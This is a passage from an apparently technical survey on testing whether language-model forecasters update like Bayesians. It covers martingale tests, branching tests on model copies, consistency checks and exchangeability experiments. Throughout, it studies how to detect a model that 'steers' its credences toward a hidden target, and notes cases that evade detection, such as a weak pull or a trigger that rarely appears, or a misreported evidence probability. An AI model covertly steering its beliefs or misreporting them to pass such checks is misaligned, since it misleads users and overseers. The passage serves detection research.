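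For the target-based statistic, the forecasts at 0.3 contribute $(-0.6)(-0.06) = 0.036$ on average, and those at 0.7 contribute $(-0.2)(-0.02) = 0.004$. The overall average is

$$0.25 \times 0.036 + 0.75 \times 0.004 = 0.012.$$

Under the pull rule, this statistic equals $\lambda$ times the average squared distance from the target, so drifts from different starting points can't cancel out.

It can still be positive for a forecaster with no target. Someone with the same recorded forecasts, which average 0.6, might overreact, so that later evidence moves each forecast, on average, a tenth of the way back to 0.6. The expected change is then +0.03 from a forecast of 0.3 and −0.01 from a forecast of 0.7.

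| Statistic | Pull toward 0.9 | Overreaction around 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | +0.03 | 0 |
| Slope of change on present credence | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mean excess movement | 0 | +0.006 |
| Mean target-based statistic, with $\pi^* = 0.9$ | +0.012 | +0.003 |

These forecasters can be distinguished by their average change but not by the slope. The pulled predictor's average change is 0.012, of which 0.003 comes from the slope and 0.009 from the drift toward the target. A researcher looking for steering should therefore report the average change along with the target-based statistic. A plot of the changes would also distinguish the two, because its line crosses zero at 0.9 for the pulled predictor and at 0.6 for the overreacting forecaster.

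If individual changes vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the pulled predictor's test statistic will typically be two standard errors above zero after about 130 independent forecasts. A pull a tenth as strong would require about 13,000 forecasts. Forecasts about related events aren't independent, since one piece of news can move them all. Augenblick and Rabin therefore adjusted their standard errors for both the person and the event in the tournament data.

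The researcher also has to choose the target $\pi^*$ before looking at the record, because trying many values and reporting the best one would find "steering" in random noise. The target also depends on how a claim is worded. If a predictor favours a party, "the party will win" has a target of 0.9 but "the party will lose" has a target of 0.1. A researcher who mixes the two without reversing one may average the steering away.

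### Honest forecasters with a wrong prior

Even a clear result in the right direction can come from a forecaster who updates correctly but is miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster conditions perfectly until the outcomes are known, but gives a credence of 0.3 to claims that turn out true 36% of the time, and 0.7 to claims that turn out true 72% of the time. The average changes from the first credence to the outcome are +0.06 and +0.02. These match the pulled predictor's average changes, so all the statistics in the table are the same for both.

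Tests on recorded sequences of forecasts have to assume that the forecaster's prior is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a forecaster with long experience of similar questions, but hard to defend for a new kind of question or a forecaster who never learns the outcomes.

In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) asks what researchers can still test if they drop this assumption. Molavi imagines a large group of people who start with identical credences and then each receive a private signal. A researcher sees everyone's credences before and after the signal and knows how often each signal actually occurs, but not how likely the people thought each signal was.

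Molavi proves that some set of beliefs about the signals would make these people Bayesian if and only if there is a constant $c$ such that, for every set $D$ of possible answers,

$$\bar\mu_1(D) \le c\,\mu_0(D).$$

Here $\mu_0(D)$ is the group's prior probability for $D$, and $\bar\mu_1(D)$ is the average of their later probabilities. If the question has a finite number of possible answers, this condition only rules out people coming to believe something they had originally given a probability of zero. It rules out nothing for a yes-or-no claim with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

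In Molavi's example, everyone starts at 0.5. A quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest become certain, so the average later credence is 0.95 and nobody's credence has gone down. This looks like blatant wishful thinking. But everyone could have believed that there was a 43.75% chance of a signal that would have refuted the claim, a 31.25% chance of the signal that leads to 0.8, and a 25% chance of the one that leads to certainty. The average is then

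$$0.4375 \times 0 + 0.3125 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.5.$$

Each person has updated correctly on what they saw. They were wrong only in expecting a signal that never came.

The familiar tests apply again if the researcher makes stronger assumptions. Molavi shows that if people know the true probabilities of the signals, their beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating exactly when their average later credence equals their prior. If they may be wrong about the probabilities but not about which signals are possible, their prior has to lie between their lowest and highest later credences, a result that Molavi extends from work by Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv. The group that moved from 0.5 to 0.8 or 1 fails both conditions. Citing an earlier version of Molavi's paper, He and colleagues claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, but the theorem supports this only for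 people with correct beliefs about the signals they will receive.

Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, restates the condition in a form that is easier to apply. Beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating on a possibly wrong model if the prior is a mixture of the average later belief and some other distribution. For a quantity with no upper or lower limit, this rules out later beliefs that, on average, give much more weight to extreme values than the prior did. But Molavi concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings.

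The result makes steering easier to reconcile with Bayesian updating. Suppose the predictor in the running example is pulled much more strongly, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a target of 0.9. It starts at 0.30 and moves to 0.75 if E occurs and to 0.50 if it doesn't. Its credence rises in both cases, so it fails Shmaya and Yariv's condition, and no model in which E and not-E are the only possible news can explain it. Molavi's weaker condition allows a model with a further possibility. The average later credence is 0.60, and 0.30 is an equal mixture of 0.60 and 0. The predictor could therefore have assigned probability 1/2 to a third piece of evidence that would have refuted A but never turned up.

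### What copies add

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares these theoretical results by what the researcher can observe. In Shmaya and Yariv's result, the researcher sees a person's credences before and after the evidence, and in Molavi's, the researcher sees how the later credences are distributed across a group. In Bohren and Hauser's, the researcher also sees people's forecasts of their own later credences.

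Researchers can learn even more from a model they can copy. Molavi has to assume a crowd of people who start with the same beliefs and respond to signals in the same way, because each person reveals only their response to the one signal they receive. Copies of a model with the same weights and prompt meet this assumption almost exactly. A branching test can also include evidence that would rarely appear in a record, and it provides the model's own probabilities for the evidence, which Molavi's researcher lacks.

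With these probabilities, the strongly pulled predictor loses its excuse. It gives E a probability of 0.4, so it must give not-E a probability of 0.6, and nothing is left over for a third possibility. Any refutation it was expecting would have to come together with either E or not-E, and the copies' credences should already take that into account. The expected later credence is

$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.60,$$

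twice the present one. Lying about E wouldn't help, because no weighted average of 0.75 and 0.50 can be as low as 0.30.

An honest model with a badly wrong prior passes this comparison, and so does a weakly pulled predictor that misreports its probability for E. The researcher needs a record to detect the misreporting.

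## Experiments that branch a language model on possible evidence

The experiments closest to a full branching test on a language model each cover part of it. Some use conditional questions without supplying evidence, others supply evidence without averaging over the other evidence the model might have received, and one has a model forecast its own later answers.

### The expected-evidence check

In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues built sets of four forecasting questions. In one set, P is that the global space industry will earn over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Q is that the Democrats will win the US House of Representatives in 2026. The other two questions are P given Q and P given not-Q. The ExpEvidence check tests for a gap between the forecast for P and the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the model's probabilities for Q and not-Q.

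Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee. They treat the forecasts as the prices of a market maker who adjusts them as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\ln(p'/p)$ if the claim is true and $\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it is false. Trades on a conditional question are void if the condition fails. The trader moves the model's four forecasts to the four coherent values that maximize the worst-case profit. A profit of 0.01 or more counts as a violation. A trader could earn roughly 0.01 from a model that gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation.

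This threshold is too coarse to detect mild steering. The predictor in the opening example starts at 0.30, gives E a probability of 0.4, and moves to 0.7 or 0.2. If those later credences replace the conditional forecasts in the formula, the guaranteed profit is about 0.011, which barely counts as a violation. The predictor with a 10% pull toward 0.9 moves to 0.63 or 0.18, so its guaranteed profit is about 0.004 and it passes. It also passes Paleka and colleagues' second measure, which compares the gap with the random error of a forecaster that estimates each probability from 400 simulated outcomes.

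Even so, models often exceeded the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini did so on nearly half of the question sets, whether from forecasting platforms or news articles. GPT-4o-mini exceeded it on 27% of the news sets, and GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning first, on 35% of a set of questions about events up to 2028. The check predicted accuracy poorly on the news questions, where forecasters' average violations had a correlation of −0.11 with their squared errors. The correlation was 0.71 for a simpler check, which requires the forecast for P times the forecast for Q given P to equal the forecast for both P and Q.

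Later forecasters have improved only modestly on this check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning cut the average guaranteed profit on ExpEvidence from 0.041 to 0.034 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-4o had scored 0.031 on the 2028 questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with news search, but only on negations, sets of exclusive outcomes and claims that imply one another. The paper also trained a second model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise them together. This cut the inconsistencies by 82–90% and the squared error by 9%. Revising forecasts afterwards can therefore make a system's answers much more coherent without changing how the original forecaster responds to news.

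ExpEvidence is a static check, so it doesn't show whether a copy of the model that learned Q would change its forecast for P to the one the model gave for P given Q.

The current static measure is the Dutch-book profit of Andrews and Sarkar, published in September 2026. It replaces a list of separate checks with one calculation that covers every constraint among a set of events. They collected 365,100 answers about stock returns from 15 models. On questions about the next day's return, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Naming the company and adding a real news headline about it made GPT-OSS-120B considerably less coherent, which matters for branching tests because every branch adds news to the prompt.

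### Comparing updates with Bayes' theorem

When a researcher puts evidence in the prompt, the model's new answer is not guaranteed to equal a conditional probability. *BED-LLM* (2025), a paper on choosing informative questions, writes $p(a \mid b)$ for the conditional probability that follows from a joint distribution over $a$ and $b$, and $p(a; b)$ for a model's distribution over $a$ when $b$ is in its context. $p(a; b)$ need not come from any joint distribution.

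Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how closely the two agree. In one of their examples, a text about literature continues "My favourite author is", and the model assigns probabilities to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." For two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' theorem says how far the log odds should move:

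$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

The expected update depends on how likely the model is to write the evidence after each author's name. The observed update depends on how likely the model is to write each name with and without the evidence. A separate instance of the model supplies each probability, so no answer can influence another. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates, calculated here over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories.

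| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Observed change per unit expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Larger models did better, and across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. But every model moved less than half as far as its own probabilities required, and even the largest Qwen model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Imran and colleagues don't know why the models underreact, but they suspect it is connected to the evidence sentences being much less probable, as strings of words, than the names.

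A high coefficient is weak evidence against steering, because adding a constant to every update doesn't change the correlation. Suppose a predictor raises the odds of A by an extra factor of 1.56 whatever it learns. In the running example, it moves to 0.70 after E and to 0.15 otherwise, instead of 0.6 and 0.1. Its observed updates correlate perfectly with the expected ones, but its average later credence is 0.37, above the 0.30 it started with. A researcher would have to check the intercept of the line relating observed to expected updates to find this bias.

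Underreaction has the opposite effect on the two measurements. A predictor that moves its log odds half as far as it should ends up at 0.445 or 0.179, for a weighted average of 0.285. This large error is clear from the slope of 0.5 but barely changes the average.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient not only to word probabilities but also to beliefs that a model states and beliefs decoded from inside the network with a linear model. This addresses one of Imran and colleagues' own doubts, namely whether the probability of a string of words reflects the belief a model would act on.

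The models in their study were also small, and none had been trained to follow instructions or reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models in an invented world of protein classes, where the researchers could calculate the correct posterior. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posteriors exactly in the simpler version and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they could run code, they also came close to the correct posteriors in versions that have no exact solution.

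These results show that a model can do the calculation when someone supplies a prior and the relevant probabilities. In a forecast about an election or a company, the model has to supply those numbers itself, and steering could affect any of them.

### Equal predictions with different futures

A model's credence alone doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, but another head should change the first person's estimate much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the belief's content and define the belief's weight as the number of new observations that prediction is worth.

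They brought nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, to similar predictions about a coin by different routes. One prompt contained a complete record of the tosses and another only the number of heads and tails. Others stated a probability as a source's report or as an instruction. The researchers then added the same new tosses to each prompt, usually sixteen, and asked again. If the old evidence had a proportion $\pi$ of heads and the $m$ new tosses a proportion $\kappa$, they fitted

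$$p_{\text{later}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

The weight $w$ measures how strongly the later answer depends on the old evidence relative to the new. For a Bayesian who begins with a uniform prior, $w$ equals the number of old tosses, whether the prompt lists the tosses or gives only their counts.

The weight that models gave to earlier tosses depended heavily on how the prompt presented them. Models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed them, and of 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Larger models were no closer to 64. In the most direct comparison, Li and colleagues selected lists and totals that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses. In four of six models, the estimate based on totals moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In a fifth, the estimate based on the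 list moved 2.5 times as far as the other, and in the sixth both moved by similar amounts. When three of the models wrote out their reasoning first, they recorded the counts, added the new tosses and gave the earlier tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

A test of the average would not detect differences in how far a model's estimate moves after new evidence. Suppose a model estimates the chance of heads at 0.55 and gives that estimate the weight of $w$ tosses. After one more toss, its estimate becomes $(0.55w+1)/(w+1)$ for heads or $0.55w/(w+1)$ for tails. Weighted by 0.55 and 0.45, these average 0.55 for every value of $w$, so the martingale property always holds. But with a weight of 9 the estimate moves to 0.595 or 0.495, and with a weight of 64 it moves only to about 0.557 or 0.542.

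The extreme case is a credence that evidence doesn't move at all. When Li and colleagues told models to assume a particular probability and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, no model revised the instructed value after new tosses. That is reasonable when the prompt contains the instruction. But a predictor that had reached a target credence and stayed there regardless of evidence would behave the same way, and it would pass the martingale test because its expected later credence would equal its present one. To detect this, a researcher must compare the credence in each branch with what the evidence in that branch supports.

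The wording of the question matters too. When the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, four of the models did revise the instructed value, although a Bayesian would answer both questions from the same belief. A branching test therefore has to use exactly the same question before and after the evidence.

### Asking a model to predict its answer

The self-forecast test does not require listing the possible evidence. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three language models gave the most divergent answers. They then prompted each model under test in three ways. In the first, they asked it to state immediately its probability of taking each action. In the second, they asked it to reason step by step before giving the probabilities.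 In the third, they told it that it was about to reason through the dilemma but should not start yet, and asked it to predict the probabilities its "future self" would give.

Naphade and colleagues averaged ten answers of each kind. They measured the distance between distributions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For example, if a model gives an action an average probability of 0.70 after reasoning, a prediction of 0.65 has a divergence of about 0.006 and an immediate answer of 0.50 has a divergence of 0.082. GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were.

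So GPT 5.2 could partly predict a change that it didn't make in its immediate answer. This would violate reflection if the probabilities were credences in a factual claim, since a model that predicts it will answer 0.65 after thinking has no reason to answer 0.50 now. But they are probabilities of choosing an action, and a person can correctly expect to choose one action on impulse and another after thinking without being inconsistent. The experiment also involves more reasoning but no new evidence.

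The result may occur because the model knows something about how it reasons, or only because the request for a prediction makes it consider the dilemma more carefully. Across the study's four tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, which supports self-knowledge. But in Qwen3-32B, the prediction prompt also spread the network's attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. In a sample case, copying that attention pattern into the immediate-answer run reproduced 24% of the difference between the two answers. Naphade and colleagues suggest that the wider attention produces a broader analysis, similar to what written reasoning would produce, which would make the "prediction" partly a better immediate answer.

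A version for factual forecasts would ask the model for its present credence, the later credence it expects and its actual later credence, each in a separate session. Otherwise, a model that sees its first two answers together could make them agree without predicting its later credence. The model would also need to know what kind of evidence was coming, because it may expect to give one answer after more thought and another after reading tomorrow's newspaper.

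### The steps of a branching test

None of these experiments combines the model's own probabilities for the evidence with the credences that copies of the model reach after receiving it. A full branching test on one claim A would do this in six steps.

1. The researcher writes a list of messages the model might receive next, worded so that exactly one of them will arrive. "No report by Friday" counts as a message if silence is possible.
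2. Fresh copies, each in a new session with the same background information, give their credence in A. Other copies give the probability of each message.
3. For each message, another set of fresh copies receives the original background and that message, then answers the same question about A.
4. The researcher repeats every question many times and averages the answers.
5. The researcher multiplies each branch's average credence by the probability of its message, adds the results and subtracts the original credence.
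6. The researcher puts an error bar on this gap, and also compares each branch separately with the conditional credence that the model gave in advance.

A fresh copy is important because, as *BayesBench* (2026) notes, the model's earlier answers stay in its context when evidence arrives over several turns. A model that has just written "30%" might stay near that figure for consistency, or might change it because being asked again suggests that it should. Its new answer would then reflect that habit as well as the evidence.

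In the second step, copies that answer separately about each message may give probabilities that add up to 1.1 or 0.9 instead of 1. The average in the fifth step would then be too high or too low even if no credence in A changed. With two messages, the researcher can ask about one and subtract its probability from 1, as ExpEvidence does. With more, the researcher can ask one copy for all the probabilities, or divide each probability by the total and report how far the total was from 1.

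The error bar must include the uncertainty in every average. For two messages, let $q$ be the probability of the first, $c_0$ the original credence, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the credences in the branches. If $v_0$, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_q$ are the squared standard errors of the averages, then approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 = v_0 + q^2 v_1 + (1-q)^2 v_2 + (c_1-c_2)^2 v_q.$$

Suppose single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.08 and the researcher collects twenty for each question. In the opening example, the standard error is then about 0.024. The gap of 0.10 is more than four times as large, and the gap of 0.06 from the 10% pull is about two and a half times as large. A gap of 0.03, like the one from a trigger with a 5% chance of appearing, would not be distinguishable from sampling noise. This standard error applies to one claim, and detecting a weak drift across a whole topic requires many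 claims as well as many answers.

More samples reduce random variation but not errors that all the samples share. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), on how presentation affects updates, warns that a model's stated probabilities may stick at round numbers or collapse to extreme values. If every copy rounds 0.33 to 0.30, the average will be 0.30 however many copies are sampled. A researcher can ask the question in several wordings and, where possible, read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model. Another set of copies should receive an irrelevant message of similar length. Li and colleagues, for example, gave some models a passage about a town library. Any average movement in those copies suggests how large the effects unrelated to evidence may be.

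The researcher should also run the test on a problem with a known answer. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* supplies a suitable one. An analyst considers two hypotheses about a series of trials: that success has a probability of exactly 1/2, or that its probability could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After five successes in a row, an analyst who began with equal credence in the two should give the second a credence of 16/19, or 0.842. A sixth success would raise it to 0.901 and a failure would lower it to 0.604. The analyst's probability of a sixth success is 0.801, and

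$$0.801 \times 0.901 + 0.199 \times 0.604 = 0.842.$$

A model that shows a gap here probably has trouble with the calculation, since a result about abstract trials would serve no obvious goal. A gap of similar size on a politically sensitive claim would then be weak evidence of steering.

### What a copy could be told

The first step is to list messages rather than facts. The Monty Hall problem shows why. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and must open one of the other doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both have goats. The host opens door 3.

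Let A be the claim that the car is behind door 1. If we suppose only that door 3 has a goat, A has a probability of 1/2, because doors 1 and 2 are still equally likely. But once the host has opened door 3, the probability of A should be 1/3, the same as before. The host opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1 and always if it is behind door 2, so door 2 is now twice as likely as door 1.

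Now suppose a researcher builds a branching test from the facts "door 3 has a goat" and "door 3 has the car", which have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. One copy hears that the host has opened door 3 to reveal a goat, and correctly answers 1/3. The other hears that the car is behind door 3 and answers 0. The average is

$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 \times 0 = \tfrac29,$$

which is 1/9 below the original credence. The test has failed a model that made no mistake. A model that makes the usual mistake and answers 1/2 after seeing the goat would pass, because $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$.

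The correct list contains the host's two possible actions, opening door 2 and opening door 3, each with probability 1/2. A copy should answer 1/3 in either branch, which gives an average of 1/3. The model that answers 1/2 in both branches now fails because its average, 1/2, is too high by 1/6.

| List of possibilities | Model that correctly answers 1/3 | Model that wrongly answers 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
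| Door 3 has a goat, or the car | Average 2/9, fails | Average 1/3, passes |
| Host opens door 2, or door 3 | Average 1/3, passes | Average 1/2, fails |

A news source may choose what to report, as the host in the Monty Hall problem chooses which door to open. If a company announces good trial results promptly and bad ones late or never, then "the trial succeeded" and "the company announced success" have different probabilities, and so do failure and silence. A model may also respond differently to the same claim from the company and from a regulator. The researcher should therefore ask the model for the probability that a specific source will make a specific report, then give the model's copies that report in the same words used in the question.

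In a branching test on a real event, the researcher tells one copy of the model that E has happened and another that it hasn't, so at least one of the reports is false. If the copies suspect this, they may ignore the messages and both stay at 0.30. Their average will then match the original credence, but the test won't have shown how the model responds to news it believes. Comparing the branches with the earlier conditional credences of 0.6 and 0.1 would reveal the lack of movement, but not whether the copies disbelieved the messages or ignored evidence they believed. Asking each copy how likely it now thinks E is would help to distinguish these explanations.

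## Experiments in which a language model generates its own future data

A researcher can avoid listing the possible evidence by having the model generate it. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* introduces the idea with a drug company that is comparing a new headache medicine with ibuprofen. The trial has 100 patients, 50 on each drug, and records whether each patient is symptom-free after four hours. Halfway through, to decide whether to continue, the company shows a language model the first 50 results and has it generate the other 50. The company repeats this many times and continues the trial if the new drug does well enough on average. Whether it should trust this procedure depends on how the order of the patients affects the model's predictions.

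### When order doesn't matter

The order in which patients joined the trial carries no information about the drug. A predictor that ignores this order gives the same probability to every ordering of the same outcomes, such as "well, well, ill" and "ill, well, well". Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable.

Exchangeable results need not be independent. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours. If the draws are with replacement, each white ball raises the probability that the next is white, because it is evidence about the mix. But the order in which the colours appear makes no difference.

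De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless sequence of yes-or-no results as exchangeable predicts as if the results had a fixed but unknown long-run frequency $\theta$. The predictor acts as though it had a prior distribution $\pi$ over $\theta$ and considered the results independent once $\theta$ was known. The probability of a particular sequence of $n$ results with $s$ successes is then

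$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int \theta^s (1-\theta)^{n-s}\, d\pi(\theta),$$

which depends on the number of successes and not on their order. The theorem lets researchers ask whether a language model learns like a Bayesian without looking for a prior inside it. If the model's predictions are exchangeable, a suitable prior must exist.

Nobody can check every ordering, so the experiments check a consequence. Swapping patient 51 with patient 100 can't change any probability, so these two patients must have the same chance of recovery given the first 50 results. In general,

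$$P(X_{n+1} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(X_{n+k} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

for every later position $k$. A sequence that satisfies this after every possible history is conditionally identically distributed.

Suppose that 15 of the first 25 patients on the new drug recovered, and that the predictor started out considering all values of $\theta$ equally likely. Its probability of recovery for the next patient is 16/27, or 0.593. If that patient recovers, the probability for the one after rises to 17/28, and otherwise it falls to 16/28. The average is

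$$\tfrac{16}{27} \times \tfrac{17}{28} + \tfrac{11}{27} \times \tfrac{16}{28} = \tfrac{16}{27},$$

so the two patients have the same chance. The successive predictions form a martingale, which is why this literature calls the condition the martingale property.

The condition is weaker than exchangeability, so a model that fails the test is not exchangeable, but one that passes may not be either. For example, a predictor might always move its probability a fifth of the way toward the latest result, counted as 1 or 0. From 0.5, a success followed by a failure takes it to 0.6 and then 0.48, while a failure followed by a success takes it to 0.4 and then 0.52. Order matters because recent results count for more, yet the expected next prediction always equals the present one. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that such order-dependent martingales exist. According to *Bayesian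 predictive inference without a prior* (2021), the condition implies exchangeability if the sequence is also stationary, which means that it has the same statistical behaviour wherever one starts reading it.

### Uncertainty as missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, built a method of statistical inference on this condition. In their view, the company is uncertain about the drug only because it hasn't seen every patient who might take it. The company can measure that uncertainty by inventing results for the missing patients. It samples one result from its current prediction, updates as if the result were real, and repeats. Each completed dataset gives a recovery rate, and the distribution of these rates over many completions is the martingale posterior. If the predictions come from a Bayesian model and the invented data continue without end,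 this distribution matches the ordinary Bayesian posterior, by a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949.

The martingale condition ensures that inventing data adds no information or bias, but it doesn't ensure that the uncertainty is the right size. In the example, data for 25 patients on the new drug are still missing, and the predictor expects 14.8 of them to recover. If it updates on each invented patient, the number of recoveries varies between completions with a standard deviation of about 3.3. If it instead samples all 25 at a fixed probability of 0.593, the standard deviation is only 2.5. The second predictor satisfies the condition exactly but understates the uncertainty about the drug.

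### An identity that always holds

The original martingale property compares credences in the same claim at two times, whereas the condition here compares credences in two claims, one about patient 51 and one about patient 52. Within the data it generates, a language model can violate this condition but not the original property.

A language model produces one small piece of text at a time, each with a probability that depends on everything before it. As Fortini and Petrone explain, any complete set of one-step predictions defines exactly one probability law for the whole sequence. The law of total probability therefore applies: the model's probability that patient 52 recovers, before it has generated patient 51, equals the average of the credences it will have about patient 52 afterwards. This holds however odd the predictions are. Suppose the model gives patient 51 a probability of 0.59,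 then gives patient 52 a probability of 0.66 if patient 51 recovered and 0.60 if not. The average is

$$0.59 \times 0.66 + 0.41 \times 0.60 \approx 0.635.$$

The model had this credence about patient 52 from the start, so its credence that patient 52 will recover has no expected drift. The model considers patient 52 more likely to recover than patient 51.

Such a difference is sensible for many kinds of data. A model that continues a list of monthly temperatures from Oslo should predict a warmer June than February. The two probabilities must be equal only if the order of the data doesn't matter, as in a randomized trial.

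A model can give conflicting probabilities for a single claim when a researcher obtains them by two routes. The company could have the model fill in patient 51 immediately, or fill in the other missing patients first and patient 51 last. These are different prompts, and generating text piece by piece does not guarantee that the answers agree. If the probability for patient 51 is 0.59 by the first route and averages 0.64 by the second, the company has two forecasts for the same person. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination" because data the model made up has changed its prediction, on average. A researcher could also ask the model in words for patient 100's chance of recovery and compare the answer with how often the model generates a recovery for that patient.

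### Coins, numbers and an invented disease

Falck and colleagues published their experiments in 2024, using Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose three kinds of data for which they knew the true process:

- coin tosses, written as 1 or 0, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a 1;
- numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
- records of an invented disease, which affected 70% of the patients with a fever and 30% of those without.

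The prompts for coins and numbers described the data as independent and identically distributed, which implied that order was irrelevant. In these experiments the models saw 20, 50 or 100 observations, then continued the sequence for half as many or twice as many steps. The researchers collected 200 continuations for each setting, and 80 for the disease records.

The first test statistic is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. It should be close to zero if early and late observations have the same distribution. The second statistic tests whether a generated value is more strongly related to the next value than to later ones, which would also violate the condition. Falck and colleagues compared both statistics with the range that a Bayesian model produced under the same procedure. A third statistic measures how much the estimated frequency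 or mean varies between continuations. This variation should shrink at a known rate as the model is given more real data.

On short continuations of coin tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian range. The main exceptions were GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3 (2.7 billion parameters). On continuations twice as long as the observed data, more models fell outside that range. Falck and colleagues also had Llama 2 and Mistral generate 1,000 tosses after 100 observed tosses, and the sequences drifted steadily toward 1.

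The models did worse on the other data. When the mean was −1 and there were 100 observed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 failed in another way. Its numbers had a variance of 0.71, but a Bayesian who knew that the true variance was 1 and was unsure of the mean would generate numbers with a variance above 1. On the disease records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the range.

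Short continuations give a weaker test than long ones, so a model that passes on short continuations and fails on long ones hasn't necessarily behaved like a Bayesian and then stopped. For a fair coin and 200 continuations, a rough calculation puts the Bayesian range for the first statistic at about ±0.028 with 25 generated tosses and ±0.014 with 100. If a model's probability of a 1 rises by 0.001 with every toss, the two halves differ by about 0.0125 on the short continuations, which is within the range, and by 0.05 on the long ones, which is well outside it. The same constant drift could therefore pass the short test and fail the long one.

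Falck and colleagues expected the model to lose track of the task in some long continuations, so they gave more weight to short ones and removed outliers before computing the statistics. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each step will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones.

Training seems to matter too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models in the study that were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on coin sequences with random frequencies brought it closer to the condition, though it still failed some checks.

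### What "not Bayesian" means here

Falck and colleagues show that the language models they tested don't treat the data as draws from one fixed, unknown distribution. They conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis that language models learn from examples in a prompt by Bayesian inference, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. They also argue that unusual priors over $\theta$ are unlikely to explain the results. GPT-3.5, for instance, would need a very strong prior to account for its confidence with little data and a weak one to account for its uncertainty with a lot of data.

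But a Bayesian might doubt that $\theta$ is fixed. Someone who thinks that the coin may be wearing down, or that a long list of digits in a document will probably turn into something else, can update perfectly and still expect toss 150 to differ from toss 51. A language model's one-step predictions define a single probability distribution over sequences, so its generated sequence always fits some Bayesian explanation of this kind. However, the prompt ruled that explanation out, so the models either failed to apply the instruction or gave it less weight than their general expectations about text. The invented patients are unreliable in both cases, so the distinction hardly matters for the drug company.

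Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable and ask how much accuracy they lose as a result. They measure this loss as the expected extra penalty, in bits, under a logarithmic score from using a model's probabilities instead of a Bayesian's. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B are nearly Bayesian. After 256 yes-or-no observations, their extra penalties were 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, respectively. These figures are for model probabilities mixed with a 1% share of equal probabilities, which prevents extreme penalties.

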